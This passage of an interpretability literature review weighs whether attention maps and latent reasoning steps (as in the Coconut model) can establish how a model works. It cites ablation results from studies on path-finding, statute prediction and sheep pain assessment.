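Aswal and colleagues are the most sceptical, and count attention among the kinds of evidence that cannot establish a mechanism on its own. Their study looked at models that reason in vectors instead of words, not at attention heads. One of these models, Coconut, feeds its internal vectors back in as input several times before answering. Earlier researchers had tested it on puzzles about finding a path through a network. They saw the probability of the right nodes rise with each step, and took this as a sign that the model was searching through the possible paths.

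A control model without the feedback showed the same rise. Removing the intermediate steps from Coconut barely changed its accuracy on these puzzles (97.8%, compared with 98.0%), but cut its accuracy on arithmetic problems from 35.7% to 7.7%. So whether a model uses something can depend on the task, and a negative result on one task doesn't rule out its use on another. Aswal and colleagues also acknowledge that several explanations may fit the result of the same intervention.

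Kadem and Zheng agree that causal claims need interventions, but they defend looking at maps as a source of hypotheses. Katzy and colleagues go further and describe attention patterns as a signal that can guide both analysis and intervention at scale. Both positions are compatible with Aswal and colleagues' objection to treating a pattern as proof of a mechanism, because a pattern can still help researchers choose what to test.

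Some researchers still present attention weights as explanations of single predictions. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025), which predicts the laws relevant to a court case, treats the weights on sentences as a partial explanation. It tests this by removing the sentences with the highest weights and checking whether the prediction changes. This test is sensible if the researchers also remove random sentences for comparison. *Order in the Court* (2021) cites the more basic objection that other methods already measure which words matter to a prediction, so there may be little reason to use attention for this.

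An attention map can look convincing without being faithful to how the model works. *When Do Language-Grounded Explanations Help?* (2026) compares two models that assess pain from sheep's faces and explain their assessments. One had neatly organised attention maps, wrote fluent explanations and scored higher than the other (0.578 compared with 0.524). Removing its attention to the descriptions lowered its score by only 0.010, which the researchers could easily have attributed to redundancy. Only a separate intervention test revealed that its explanations did not reflect how it made its assessments, while the lower-scoring model's explanations did.
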